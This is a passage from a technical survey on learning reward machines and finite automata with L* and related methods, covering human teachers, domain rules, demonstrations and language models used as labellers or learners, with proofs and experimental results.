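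Gaon and Brafman prove that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) converges to an optimal one with probability 1, under two assumptions:

- A finite automaton can express how the rewards depend on the history.
- The underlying reinforcement learning algorithm converges to an optimal policy on ordinary tasks and always chooses every action in every state with at least some fixed probability ε > 0.

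The proof relies on L* asking a bounded number of questions. If each step goes as intended with probability at least c, an attempt at a trace of m steps succeeds with probability at least c^m, so the agent eventually produces the trace. By the same argument, the agent eventually meets a counterexample to any wrong hypothesis. The constant is smaller in this case because the agent also has to pick the right actions by chance. Once L* has the correct automaton, the task is an ordinary Markov decision process.

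This proof does not cover the program that Gaon and Brafman tested, because the program labels a trace bad after k failed attempts. In their robot experiments, every action works only 60% of the time, so an attempt at a ten-step trace succeeds with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. With a limit of 100 attempts, the agent would fail to produce the trace 55% of the time, and L* would get a wrong label if the trace earns a reward. Any fixed k leaves some chance of a wrong label. If the agent later produces the trace, L* receives a counterexample that contradicts its table, and it has no way to resolve the contradiction.

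Removing the limit would not solve the problem, because L* also queries traces that can't happen, such as one in which a robot crosses the room in a single step. For these traces c is zero, and the agent would keep trying forever. The proof assumes that c is always positive, so it does not cover such queries.

In the experiments, the results depended heavily on whether the agent could produce the traces needed to answer L*'s queries. In a "bandit" problem, the agent repeatedly chooses one of several levers and earns a reward for a pattern such as lever 1 four times and then lever 3. The agent can carry out any sequence, so it answers every query correctly on the first attempt. L* did much better there than EDSM, a passive algorithm that starts from a tree of stored traces and merges its states.

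Gaon and Brafman combined L* with R-max, a reinforcement learning algorithm that explores heavily, in a 5 × 5 grid where a robot cleans stains and picks fruit. The automaton read complete descriptions of the world instead of named events, so it had hundreds of possible letters. When the reward was for picking fruit after cleaning every stain, L* with R-max made no significant progress in 25 million steps. The agent could produce too few of the queried traces, and L* built a large automaton that fitted only that map. EDSM, which can use whatever traces the agent happens to collect, led to a good policy after about 8 million steps. But when the robot had to pick fruit immediately after two moves to the right, L* reached the optimal policy and EDSM did not.

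### Rewarding the agent for answering

Xu and colleagues train the agent to answer membership queries. For each queried trace, their algorithm AFRAI-RL builds a small temporary reward machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the next event of the trace occurs. The agent keeps separate value estimates for these temporary rewards and for the real ones, so practising a query doesn't distort what it has learned about the task. However, the agent can receive the full temporary reward without producing the queried trace. For the query "c o", this happens if it collects coffee, breaks a decoration and then reaches the office.

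AFRAI-RL also stops after a fixed number of episodes, 500 in the experiments, and answers "no". But it treats these answers as provisional and keeps a list of them with their traces. If the agent produces one of those traces in a later run, AFRAI-RL changes the answer and checks the observation table again. This removes the flaw in Gaon and Brafman's shortcut, since a wrong "no" lasts only until the agent happens to produce the trace.

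Xu and colleagues prove that their agent almost surely converges to an optimal policy if each episode has at least

2^(|M| + 1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of states in the environment and |A| the number in the reward machine. Their office grid has 9 × 12 cells. If each cell is a state, the formula requires more than 10³³ steps per episode, whereas the experiments used 200 to 800. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the algorithm can work with much shorter episodes, but the theorem doesn't explain why it did.

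The experiments compared AFRAI-RL with three other methods. Two of them, JIRP, from *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and LRM, learn reward machines passively from collected traces. The third, PPO2, is a standard deep learning method, which was given a history of past states as memory. The table gives the average number of training steps before the agent reached an optimal policy, over ten runs per task. The agent never reached one with LRM or PPO2.

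| Task | Training limit | AFRAI-RL | JIRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, four visits in order | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | not reached |
| Office, repeating a sequence of three visits | 2,000,000 | 1,800,000 | not reached |
| Office, six visits in order | 6,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Minecraft-like grid, make a hammer | 400,000 | 190,000 | not reached |
| Minecraft-like grid, make a spear | 250,000 | 170,000 | not reached |

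In their introduction, Xu and colleagues describe the smallest advantage as 88.8% faster, but taking 4 million steps instead of 4.5 million saves about 11%. The comparison counts only steps in a simulator, so it supports asking targeted questions over waiting for informative traces only where attempts require almost no resources.

### Planning the answers in a known environment

If the agent already knows how its actions affect the environment and lacks only the reward rule, it can calculate how to produce a queried trace. For this case, Rens and colleagues compute two strategies. The first maximises the chance of success per attempt, and the second minimises the expected number of steps until the trace occurs, including restarts. They used the second in all their experiments because a risky shortcut can be faster than a careful route when restarting is quick.

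To look for counterexamples, the agent follows the best strategy under the current hypothesis. Rens and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, it either finds a counterexample or earns the long-run average reward that the hypothesis predicts. This is because the agent eventually settles into a set of situations that it never leaves. It will notice if the true machine ever gives a different reward there than the hypothesis predicts, and otherwise it receives exactly the predicted rewards.

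This guarantee is of little use if the hypothesis predicts too little reward. The first coffee hypothesis rejects everything, so it predicts a reward of 0 whatever the agent does, and an agent that stands still will never find a counterexample. Rens and colleagues therefore ask a domain expert for an average reward that a good agent should be able to reach. If the hypothesis predicts less, it must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. As long as the expert's figure is no higher than the true optimum, the agent will eventually earn at least that much on average.

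The researchers tested the method in three simulated domains. The values below are average rewards per step.

| Domain | Membership queries | Counterexamples | Best possible value | Expert's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt | 835 | 509 | 9.884 | 9 |
| Delivering mail and doughnuts | 6,060 | 152 | 0.383 | 0.3 |
| Small grid with two events | 850 | 248 | 0.1624 | 0.15 |

The agent learned the correct machine in each domain and earned much more reward than a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. But the network received only a count of each past event, not the order of events, so it was a weak baseline for tasks that depend on order. Rens and colleagues also do not explain how 509 counterexamples arose in the treasure hunt, where the machine has five states and L* therefore needs at most five hypotheses by their own proof.

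### Rewards that vary by chance

All these methods assume that the same trace always earns the same reward. Dohmen, Topper and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, change the coffee task so that the coffee machine makes weak coffee 10% of the time, and delivering weak coffee to the office earns no reward. The trace "c o" then usually earns 1 but sometimes earns 0. No deterministic reward machine over these events fits both results.

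Their learner stores in each table cell how often each reward occurred. It treats two cells as different if, for some reward, the observed frequencies differ by more than

√(½ · ln(2/C)) · (1/√N + 1/√N′),

where N and N′ are the numbers of observations in the two cells. C sets how cautious the test is, and Dohmen and colleagues suggest 1/M³ after M samples in all. To tell "coffee, then office", which succeeds 90% of the time, from an office visit without coffee, which never does, the learner would need 53 observations of each if M is 1,000. A simulator can supply these easily. A person whose occasional slips made their answers look random would have to answer the same question 53 times.

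To answer an equivalence query, the agent runs the environment and the hypothesis side by side for a fixed number of rounds. A run that is impossible under the hypothesis is a counterexample. If none occurs, the learner stops. The agent keeps learning during these rounds, so its runs are not independent draws from one distribution. The sampling formula therefore doesn't give an error bound for a given number of rounds. Dohmen and colleagues prove convergence only in the limit.

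### Learning from an expert's choices

The 2026 method of Shehab and colleagues uses the policy of an expert at the task instead of rewards. It needs the probability that the expert takes each action in each place after each possible history. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two histories, the reward machine must be in different states after them. The difference in behaviour tells the two histories apart, as a separating continuation does in L*. In the coffee task, an expert in the corridor would walk towards the office after collecting coffee and towards the coffee machine otherwise.

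A constraint solver lists reward machines, together with labelling functions, that are consistent with all the differences found so far. The learner samples these candidates and searches for pairs of histories that about half of the sampled candidates assign to the same state and half to different states. It then checks how the expert's policy treats those pairs.

Shehab and colleagues tested this on a 4 × 4 grid. In one task, a robot had to patrol four rooms in order. After histories of up to six steps, 1,152 candidates remained. The learner then lengthened the histories one step at a time, checking at most 250 pairs at each length. With 200 sampled candidates, it had found the correct machine and labelling by 13 steps in 96.6% of 30 trials, apart from the names of states and events. Choosing pairs at random left an average of 378 candidates. An exhaustive search also succeeded, using histories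 of up to nine steps, but it produced 414 million pairs that had to lead to different states, compared with 292,000 for the selective method.

The experiments assumed exact knowledge of the expert's policy. With a person, the learner would have to estimate the policy from demonstrations or ask, "Would you go the same way here if you had not collected the coffee?" Answering one such question may be easier than judging an automaton, but answering 250 for each additional step would not be. The method also cannot distinguish two reward machines that lead to the same behaviour.

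### Errors that the agent's policy hides or exposes

The three-state coffee hypothesis and the correct automaton give the same label to every trace without x. If the agent's policy avoids decorations, its runs provide no evidence about what happens when one breaks, however many runs there are. The agent earns all the reward the hypothesis predicts, so the hypothesis is harmless for that policy in that office. If someone then moves a decoration onto a shorter route, we can't tell from the old runs whether the agent will go round it.

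*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* points out that several machines can encode the same reward function. They must agree on traces that the environment allows but may differ on all others. An agent that learns only from its own runs therefore cannot tell these machines apart, and if its policy visits only a small part of the environment, many more machines will fit the runs it has seen.

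Optimisation changes which errors matter. Suppose the route across a decoration takes 10 steps and the route around it takes 12. Under the three-state hypothesis, with a discount of 1% per step, a delivery is worth 0.904 by the first route and 0.886 by the second. The difference is only 2%, but an optimal policy for this hypothesis crosses the decoration every time. When a hypothesis wrongly accepts a trace, the agent can earn a reward it should not get, and it will tend to choose such traces if they are easier to produce than good ones.

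Wrong rejections have the opposite effect. If a mislabelled "c c o" has produced an automaton in which a second coffee undoes the first, the agent learns not to step on the coffee machine twice, so it stops producing the traces that would reveal the mistake. Gaon and Brafman describe a related problem with learning from rewards. An agent that has found one rewarded sequence tends to repeat it, so L* lacks the varied traces it needs and further rewards become harder to find.

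When the environment gives the reward, the agent's tendency to seek out wrongly accepted runs helps it find counterexamples. If it crosses the decoration and receives no reward, that run is a counterexample. This is a more targeted test than acting at random, which exposed very few of the wrong formulas in Roy and Huang's simulated environments.

### When a person replaces the reward

If only a person knows what the task is, the environment's rewards no longer reveal errors in the hypothesis. The agent's reward during training is computed from the hypothesis itself, so it always matches what the hypothesis predicts. An agent trained on the three-state automaton can break a decoration in every run and receive a reward of 1 each time, and nobody will notice unless someone looks at the runs.

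Nobody would review thousands of runs, but a program can select a few. The following procedure combines the methods above with a human teacher:

1. The person gives one good trace to start with and answers L*'s membership queries from written traces, so the agent doesn't have to produce them.
2. The agent trains on the resulting hypothesis, and the program turns each run into a trace.
3. The program sets aside traces that already have a label and shows the person the remaining runs that the hypothesis accepts, shortest first.
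4. If the person calls one of them bad, L* treats it as a counterexample, and the agent trains again on the new hypothesis.
5. The process stops when the trained agent no longer produces accepted traces without a label.

With the version of L* that adds one suffix per counterexample, the person has supplied 17 labels by the time the coffee learner reaches its three-state hypothesis. What happens next depends on the office. The table covers the case where the agent's moves never fail, each episode ends at the delivery, and the program reviews only the trained policy.

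| | Best route avoids decorations | Best route crosses one |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the trained agent produces | c o | x c o |
| Runs the person has to review | 0 | 1 |
| Further membership queries | 0 | 13 |
| Labels in total | 17 | 31 |
| Final automaton | three states, wrong about x | four states, correct |

Both totals are far below the 94 labels that systematic testing needed, but the procedure guarantees much less. It checks that the trained agent is not rewarded for bad runs in its current environment, whereas systematic testing covers every trace, as long as the number of extra states is within the assumed limit.

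Also reviewing runs from early training would broaden the check, because an agent that is still exploring makes mistakes that the finished policy avoids. Suppose 1% of these runs have the trace "x c o". A person who watched 60 runs chosen at random would have only a 45% chance of seeing the trace. It is almost certain to occur in 1,000 runs, and a program that shows the person every new accepted trace will include it. Exploration also produces many harmless new traces, such as "o c o", so the person would have to label some of those too.

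The procedure misses good runs that the hypothesis rejects. The program could include a few rejected runs in each review, but most of them will really be bad. Rens and colleagues' expert value suggests an easier check. A person who knows that a delivery is possible from every starting point can say so without labelling any runs, and a hypothesis under which the agent can't earn a reward must then be wrong. The person can supply a counterexample by demonstrating one delivery, which takes much less effort than labelling random runs until a good one turns up.

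Setting aside traces with known labels can also hide a fault in the labelling function. If the alphabet has no event for spilling coffee, a run with a spill has the trace "c o", which the person has already called good, so the program never shows them the run. The person should therefore watch some runs whose traces already have labels. If they reject a run whose trace they accepted before, either they made a mistake or the events leave out something they care about.

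The agent needs a new review each time the hypothesis changes, because it will then look for the best policy under a different automaton. Random tests can bound the error rate on one trained policy's runs, but that bound doesn't apply to the next policy, which may take a route that none of the tested runs used.

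## Asking fewer questions by using what is already known

The classical version of L* asks 43 questions about the coffee task, and 29 of them concern traces in which the agent breaks a decoration (x). If the person says once that any trace containing x is bad, the learner can answer those 29 itself and ask the person only the other 14. The learner can also use this rule to reject the three-state hypothesis, which accepts "x c o", without asking the person. The only counterexample the person still has to supply is "c o", which they can provide by demonstrating one delivery at the start.

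The version of L* that adds one suffix per counterexample normally needs 29 questions. With the rule, it needs the same 14 as the classical version, because all the questions it avoids involve broken decorations. Once a learner can infer some answers, the number of questions it generates is a poor guide to how many a person will have to answer. *Implementing a Component-Based Tool for Interactive Synthesis of UML Statechart Diagrams* (Koskinen, Mäkinen and Systä, 2002) left open whether Rivest and Schapire's method would help the tool it describes, because the method might generate just those questions that the tool can't answer by itself.

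L* asks four of the 14 questions only because it adds the column "c o" to find out what x does. A learner that takes the rule as given can leave x out of the alphabet, learn a three-state automaton over c and o with ten questions, and then add a "broken" state that every x leads to.

### Advice as rewriting rules

Sometimes we know that two traces have the same label without knowing what the label is. In the coffee task, the same event twice in a row always has the same effect as once. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* expresses such facts as rewriting rules. The rule "c c → c" means that replacing two coffees in a row with one never changes a trace's label. The learner rewrites each trace until no rule applies and stores the person's answer under the result, called the normal form. Once the person has labelled "c o", the learner can reuse that answer for "c c c o", which has the same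 normal form. Rewriting must always end, and the order of the steps must not affect the result.

The learner can also check that, from every state of a hypothesis, the two sides of each rule lead to the same state. The automaton in which a second coffee undoes the first fails this check, because "c" leads from the start to "carrying coffee" and "c c" leads back to the start. Adding "o" to both gives "c o" and "c c o", which the automaton labels differently although under the rule they must have the same label. One of them must be a counterexample, and one membership query shows which.

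The rule about x needs a weaker, one-sided kind of advice: if a trace is bad, so is any trace that the rules can turn it into. Here the rules add any event before or after x. Once the person has called "x" bad, the learner can reject every other trace that contains it, so this form of the rule leaves 15 questions instead of 14. One-sided advice is generally harder to use because the learner has to work out whether the rules can turn one trace into another, rather than just compare normal forms, though for the coffee rule it only has to look for an x.

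The following counts are for the version of L* that adds one suffix per counterexample. The middle column excludes the labels of counterexamples the person supplies. For the last column, the learner makes no equivalence queries and instead looks for mistakes with the W-method, allowing for one extra state.

| What the learner knows in advance | Labels to learn the task | Labels to learn and test it |
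|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 | 94 |
| Repeating an event changes nothing | 16 | 38 |
| Any trace with x is bad | 14 | 31 |
| Both | 6 | 9 |

The saving is largest in testing, since most of the W-method's traces either contain an x or repeat an event.

A designer may also have drawn part of the automaton. Suppose the drawing shows that an office visit at the start changes nothing. The learner can then delete an "o", but only at the beginning of a trace, because deleting it elsewhere would turn "c o" into "c". *Active Automata Learning with Advice* tests such partial specifications on 100 random automata with 500 to 1,000 states. Knowing 10 to 20 of the arrows reduced membership queries by 26%.

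The reduction in queries from other rules varied. When the learner knew that repeating one particular event had no effect, it asked on average 5% fewer membership queries and 15% fewer equivalence queries. In 16 of 100 cases, it asked more membership queries than without this knowledge, because the counterexamples it received were less informative. When the system consisted of two independent components and the learner knew that the order of events from different components didn't matter, it asked on average over 60% fewer membership queries and over 90% fewer equivalence queries. Someone teaching a robot two separate errands, such as bringing coffee and delivering mail, could similarly tell it that the order of events from different errands doesn't matter.

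### Starting from a designer's scenarios

Mäkinen and Systä considered plain L* impractical for software designers because it requires far too many membership queries. In their algorithm, the Minimally Adequate Synthesizer (MAS), the designer first draws a few typical scenarios as sequence diagrams, which show the messages that the parts of a system exchange. MAS turns each diagram into a trace for the part the designer wants to model. Each symbol in the trace pairs something the part does with the message it receives next.

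These scenarios are good by definition, so they fill some of the table. MAS infers many of the other labels from the form that the finished machine must have:

- A trace without an end marker is incomplete, so its label is "no".
- Each pair determines what the part does next. If the clock shows the alarm time after someone sets a new one, MAS rejects every trace in which it does something else at that point.
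- If the part leaves a state automatically, that state has no other exit.

In the alarm clock example, the designer draws one scenario, in which someone sets the alarm, hears it and turns it off. The resulting table has 26 rows and four columns, but MAS asks the designer only three questions. For the bank software, which handles cash machine withdrawals, MAS asks no membership queries because it can build both of its proposals from the designer's scenarios alone.

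MAS also starts with only the events that occur in the scenarios, so it doesn't ask about events that nobody has shown yet. This would be risky for the coffee task, because a learner that had seen only "c o" would not have x in its alphabet and wouldn't ask about decorations until someone supplied a trace with a broken one.

### Giving a rule as an answer

Listing all the relevant rules before the first question is hard, so in *Implementing Minimally Adequate Synthesizer* (2000), Mäkinen and Systä let the designer state them while answering. She can mark any part of a question as forbidden, and MAS never again asks about a trace that contains it. In the coffee task, a person who marked x when the learner first asked about it would get 15 questions in all.

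A later version of the tool accepts "maybe", "hardly" and "later" as well as yes and no. Koskinen and colleagues explain that it lists the uncertain answers in a window, where the designer can change them. It also uses different colours to mark the parts of a question that she has already accepted, so she only has to decide whether they can occur in that order.

Smyle, a tool for designing systems whose parts send each other messages, is also based on L*. Its users classify message sequence charts, which are similar to sequence diagrams, as wanted or unwanted. Bollig, Katoen and colleagues report in *Learning Communicating Automata from MSCs* that the program answers all but a small part of the membership queries itself. No real system can receive a message before it is sent, so the user doesn't have to judge sequences where that happens. A single chart also stands for many sequences, because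 it leaves open the order of events that don't affect each other. In one of the paper's examples, the six sending and receiving events of three messages can occur in ten different orders, and one answer from the user labels all ten.

*SMA* (Bollig, Katoen and colleagues, 2010) adds patterns to this method. The user writes a formula for something that must or must not happen, or marks it on a chart. For example, a component must not receive the same message twice in a row. The program rejects every new chart that breaks a pattern and passes the rest to the user. Like the rule about x, patterns can therefore supply only negative answers.

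*Towards Interactive Learning for Model-based Software Engineering*, by Barcsa-Szabó, Várady and colleagues, describes a system that lets an engineer answer a question about a single trace with an output, an example trace, a diagram or a temporal logic formula. For a traffic light, the engineer could give a long trace that goes through red, green and yellow, or the rule that green always follows red at the next switch. The rule also covers traces the learner has not yet asked about. The system is a proof of concept, and the paper includes a worked example but no count of the questions saved.

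### Merging states instead of filling a table

The QSM algorithm of Dupont and colleagues uses membership queries but no observation table. It also starts with scenarios. It arranges the good ones in a tree, with a separate state for every beginning of a scenario, and then tries to merge pairs of states. A merge usually makes the automaton accept new traces, and QSM asks the end user about some of these traces before keeping the merge.

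In one example, a train starts and stops. If QSM merges the state after the stop with the initial state, the resulting automaton allows the train to start again. QSM therefore asks the user whether the controller may start the train again after stopping it. If she accepts all the new scenarios, QSM keeps the merge. If she rejects one, QSM adds it to the bad examples and starts over.

The original order of merges led to many questions whose answer was "no". With a better order, called blue-fringe, the learner compares all possible merges and first tries the one with the most support in the examples. In tests, this reduced the number of questions from 31 to 5 for a model of a mine pump, from 87 to 10 for a train, and from 177 to 23 for a telephone system. Blue-fringe also found the right model in all three cases, while the original order did so only for the train.

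QSM can use three kinds of domain knowledge to rule out merges:

- A fluent is a fact that certain events switch on or off, such as whether the train's doors are closed. Two states with different values can't merge.
- A goal is a requirement such as "the doors stay closed while the train is moving". QSM translates it into an automaton that detects every violation.
- A model of an external component, such as an alarm sensor, keeps states apart if the component would be in different states.

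With this knowledge, QSM again needed at most half as many questions. In the coffee task, "all decorations are intact" would be a fluent that x makes false. Knowing this would stop QSM from merging the state after an accident with the start state, which is the mistake in the three-state hypothesis. QSM would still need a goal to determine that the task has failed.

QSM depends more on its examples than L* does, because it can only merge states in its tree. If its only example were "c o", it would ask about "o", the empty trace and "c", get three refusals, and return an automaton that accepts only "c o". L* would try an office visit before the coffee because it follows every event from every state. To be sure of finding the right automaton, QSM needs examples that use every arrow of the target. Dupont and colleagues can detect some gaps in an end user's scenarios because the systems they model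 should never get stuck. If the learned model has a state with no way out, the program can ask the user what may happen next.

A short trace such as "c o" is therefore the best demonstration for L*, because it is one of the traces in the table, while longer demonstrations with detours are more useful for QSM.

### Reusing an automaton when the task changes

Suppose that a learner has the correct coffee automaton, and the person then decides that accidents after the delivery no longer matter. The new automaton also has four states and differs from the old one in a single arrow, the one for x from "delivered". How much the learner saves depends on how much of the old table it trusts:

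| What the learner keeps | What the person supplies |
|---|---|
| The rows and columns, but no labels | 31 labels |
| Also the labels of traces that don't continue after a delivery | 9 labels |
| All labels, until a counterexample contradicts one | 1 counterexample and 2 labels |

In the first case, the old prefixes and suffixes still separate the four states, so the first hypothesis is already correct. Starting from nothing would take 29 labels and two counterexamples, so reusing them avoids the search for counterexamples but saves no labels. In the second, the person has to know that only late accidents are affected. In the third, the person gives "c o x" as a run that is now good. The learner traces the disagreement to one arrow and asks for the other two labels in that row, "c o x o" and "c o x c o". If the person had changed their mind about anything else, the learner would keep using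 the outdated labels.

MAS can continue from an existing machine even if its table is lost or a designer drew the machine by hand. Mäkinen and Systä collect the paths from the start to the end that visit no state twice, and add a path through each loop. The beginnings of these paths become rows and their endings become columns. MAS reads all the labels from the machine, so it doesn't ask the designer anything. She can then add new scenarios. Mäkinen and Systä recommend rebuilding the whole table after every edit, because a small change to the machine can affect much of the table.

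### When the advice is wrong

*Active Automata Learning with Advice* warns that wrong advice can prevent the learner from finding the target. The coffee task shows how this can go unnoticed. Suppose a designer has entered both of the rules above, but the person thinks a second coffee before the delivery ruins the task. None of the nine traces the person sees contains two coffees in a row, and all nine labels agree with the usual coffee automaton, so it passes every test. Without the rules, the 94 labels would have included one for "c c o", which would have exposed the mistake.

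If the person did return "c c o" as a counterexample, the learner would look it up as "c o", find the label "good" and have no way to record the correction. The rule about x can fail in the same way if the person doesn't mind late accidents. The learner rejects "c o x" without asking, so reviewing the runs the automaton accepts won't reveal the error either.

In QSM, a mistaken goal is worse than a mistaken fluent because it excludes behaviour that the user wants. A mistaken fluent only prevents merges, so the automaton may have more states than it needs and fail to generalise.

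One precaution is to ask a few of the questions that a rule has made unnecessary. In the coffee task, asking about "c c o" and "c o x" would have caught the two errors described here and raised the total from 9 labels to 11. A few questions can't prove a rule, but they are worth asking because a rule applies to so many traces.

The learner should also be able to take back what it has inferred. MAS links each inferred label to the answer it was inferred from. If the designer withdraws that answer, the program follows the links and rechecks each linked label. Some may still follow from other answers, and others may require new questions. Smyle keeps all the classified charts and can learn the model again after a correction. The system of Barcsa-Szabó and colleagues asks the engineer to remove one of two conflicting requirements only if the conflict interferes with building the model.

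### Reported numbers of questions

The table below gives the number of membership queries that reached the teacher. For MAS, "knowledge" means the structural rules; for QSM, it means fluents, goals and component models; and in the last two rows, it means rewriting rules. The QSM figures are for the better merge order.

| Source | Target | States | Without knowledge | With knowledge | Who answered |
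|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mäkinen and Systä | Alarm clock | 4 | not given | 3 | the researchers, as an example |
| Mäkinen and Systä | Cash machine | 8 | not given | 0 | the researchers, as an example |
| Dupont and colleagues | Mine pump | 10 | 5 | 1 | a program |
| Dupont and colleagues | Train | 17 | 10 | 5 | a program |
| Dupont and colleagues | Telephone | 23 | 23 | 10 | a program |
| *Active Automata Learning with Advice* | Binary addition | 3 | 201 | 115 | a program |
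| *Active Automata Learning with Advice* | Two independent components | 208 | 226,043 | 106,100 | a program |

The figures are comparable within a row but mostly not across rows. QSM's low numbers exclude the work of preparing its starting scenarios. It began with three to ten scenarios, which averaged 8 to 11 events. The researchers had used their own tool to find and add missing scenarios until at least one version of the method could learn an adequate model. An end user would have to do that work too.

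The designer in the cash machine example answered no membership queries, but she had to judge two complete machines and find what was missing from the first. The last two rows also leave out equivalence queries. Binary addition needed one, with or without advice, and advice reduced the number for the two components from 84 to four. The number of states is also not enough to compare the tasks. Binary addition has only three states, but its alphabet has eight symbols, and the learner started with a column for each. Roy and Huang's average of about 16 labels is for finding temporal formulas of limited size, which is a different search problem.

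None of these figures comes from a study with users. Dupont and colleagues used a simulated user that never made a mistake, and they list wrong answers from end users as an important open problem. Koskinen and colleagues wrote that they had only limited experience with MAS and had not applied it to any large real-world system.

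## Letting a language model answer for the person

A rule such as "any trace with x is bad" saves questions only if someone writes it in a form the learner can apply. With a language model, the person can instead describe the task once in ordinary words, and the model labels the traces the learner proposes. Labeling then takes the person little effort, but the labels reflect the model's interpretation of the task.

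### L\*LM step by step

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2025), in *L\*LM*, ask the model only membership queries. In an earlier version of the paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) explained that when they asked for a whole automaton, its structure looked random and had little to do with the task. Their method repeats these steps:

1. The learner finds two of the smallest automata that fit all the labels so far and picks a trace on which they disagree.
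2. A program looks the trace up among the stored labels and consults the model only if it isn't there.
3. The prompt contains the person's description, the known examples, the earlier questions and answers, and a request to show the reasoning. It ends by asking whether the trace is a positive example.
4. The model can reason in free text but must finish with a fixed marker and one of three words: "yes", "no" or "unsure". The program enforces this format while the model generates its reply.
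5. The learner stores a "yes" or "no" as a label. After "unsure", it moves on to another question.

When the learner runs out of questions, it returns a smallest automaton that fits the answers. The researchers added "unsure" as an answer because the model often wrote in its reasoning that it could not tell, then gave a label anyway. They also tried L* as the learner, but it cannot handle missing answers, so they had to count "unsure" as "no".

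### Correcting the labels with demonstrations

The test task was the one Shah and colleagues used to try out comparisons. A robot must avoid lava and recharge, and if it gets wet, it must dry off before recharging. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues imagine a person who forgets to mention drying but gives two demonstrations. In one, wind pushes the robot into the water, and it detours to a drying tile before recharging.

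An existing algorithm, Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), extracts the missing rule from that detour. For each candidate automaton D, it computes how an agent with that task would behave, and from this the probability of the demonstrations ξ. It looks for the automaton with the lowest value of

−log Pr(ξ | D) + w · size(D),

where w sets the penalty for large automata. Without the drying rule, the detour is improbable, because the robot could have gone straight to the charger. Labelling "water, recharge" as bad makes the detour more probable, so DISS adds this label to the examples for the next round. The stored label then takes precedence over anything the model would have answered.

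The experiments used the open model Mixtral-8x7B, with up to 32 questions per round. Without any questions, the learner never matched the score of the correct automaton within the permitted rounds. With more questions the scores improved, and many runs ended with exactly the right automaton. Letting the model answer "unsure" clearly helped, especially with L*, but L* still did no better than the learner that compares candidates. L* queries many traces that hardly matter for the task, and each wrong label can add a state to the learned automaton.

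Even when the description included all three rules, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds of corrections. A demonstration can correct a label only if it passes a place where the rule makes a difference.

### How often the labels are right

The models of that time were poor teachers on their own. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo a verbal rule and some examples for each of the seven Tomita languages, then asked 30 questions per language. Between 1 and 30 answers were wrong, with a median of 10. Letting the models answer "unsure" changed at most three answers per language.

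These figures are weak evidence about the models. The two models had identical scores on every language, and both answered all 30 questions wrongly for two languages, where guessing would have got about half right. Some of the prompts also contradicted themselves. The rule for language 6 required the numbers of 0s and 1s to differ by a multiple of 4, but in two of the good examples they differed by 3. The prompt for language 5 required an even number of each symbol but listed 1, 0, 0, 1 as bad. The researchers report that rewording the prompts made no difference. Still, an ordinary user could easily make such mistakes, and the model would have to resolve the contradiction without asking.

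In *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning* (2024), Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez defined a teacher that may answer membership queries wrongly but always returns valid counterexamples. They used this definition in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (2026), where they tested several ways of questioning GPT-4o, including their own learner, CAPAL. A program that knew the target answered the equivalence queries.

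| How the model answers | Wrong labels | Learned exactly by L* | Learned exactly by CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 7.1% | 25.0% |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 6.8% | 39.3% | 57.1% |
| With reasoning and a second check | 4.4% | 42.9% | 67.9% |
| With reasoning and similar labelled traces | 4.7% | 53.6% | 82.1% |
| By writing a checking program once | 1.3% | 67.8% | 92.8% |

These success rates probably come from the 28 textbook exercises used in the 2024 paper rather than the 200 automata described in the 2026 paper, since all of them are multiples of 1/28 and many also appear in the 2024 paper. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the error rates matter less than the differences between the methods.

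Repeating a question doesn't remove this kind of error. For each of a set of binary numbers, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether the number was divisible by 3. The model was wrong more than half the time on several of the numbers, so a majority vote would give them the wrong label.

CAPAL instead compares prefixes over many continuations. If each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, two prefixes that lead to the same state still get different labels on an average fraction 2η(1 − η) of continuations. CAPAL separates two prefixes only if their labels differ more often than that, plus a margin for chance. This protects against isolated errors but can miss differences that appear on few continuations. In the coffee task, the start and the state after a broken decoration differ on only 5 of the 40 continuations of up to three events. With 10% wrong labels,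 their labels would differ on average on 26% of these continuations, below the threshold of about 39% at a 5% significance level. CAPAL would therefore usually merge them, as in the three-state hypothesis, and need counterexamples to separate them.

The checking program did best in this comparison, whereas Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found that programs written by the model never led to an adequate automaton. Much of the difference is probably due to how complete the description was. GPT-4o was given the full rule in the CAPAL experiments, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues left the drying rule out of the robot prompts for which they print programs. One of those programs accepts "water, recharge", although the prompt lists that trace as a bad example. A program repeats each mistake on every trace the mistake covers, and Ye and colleagues found that L* performs much worse with patterned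 errors than with random ones.

### When the model is the learner

Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, made the language model the learner instead of the teacher. The model is given labelled strings and proposes a regular expression, a compact notation for the languages that DFAs recognise. The teacher is a program that has the target language, compares the proposal with it exactly and returns counterexamples. The learner makes no membership queries.

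The model often proposed expressions that contradicted the examples it had seen, which an L* hypothesis never does. A program therefore checks each proposal against all known examples and returns any that fail to the model for repair before the teacher sees them. The model also has to write an explanation of what was wrong with its previous attempt. The targets had three to nine states, and the researchers measured their difficulty by how deeply repetitions were nested. The table shows how often two models found the target with random examples only and with the full method.

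| Depth | gpt-oss-120b, random examples | gpt-oss-120b, full method | GPT-5.4, random examples | GPT-5.4, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4% | 100% | 90.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 76.2% | 75.0% | 85.7% |

At depth 4, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting still succeeded in 85.7% of runs with the full method, compared with 38.1% for gpt-oss-120b. A model that can infer such rules from examples should make few mistakes when it labels short traces under a clearly stated rule, although the experiments didn't measure this.

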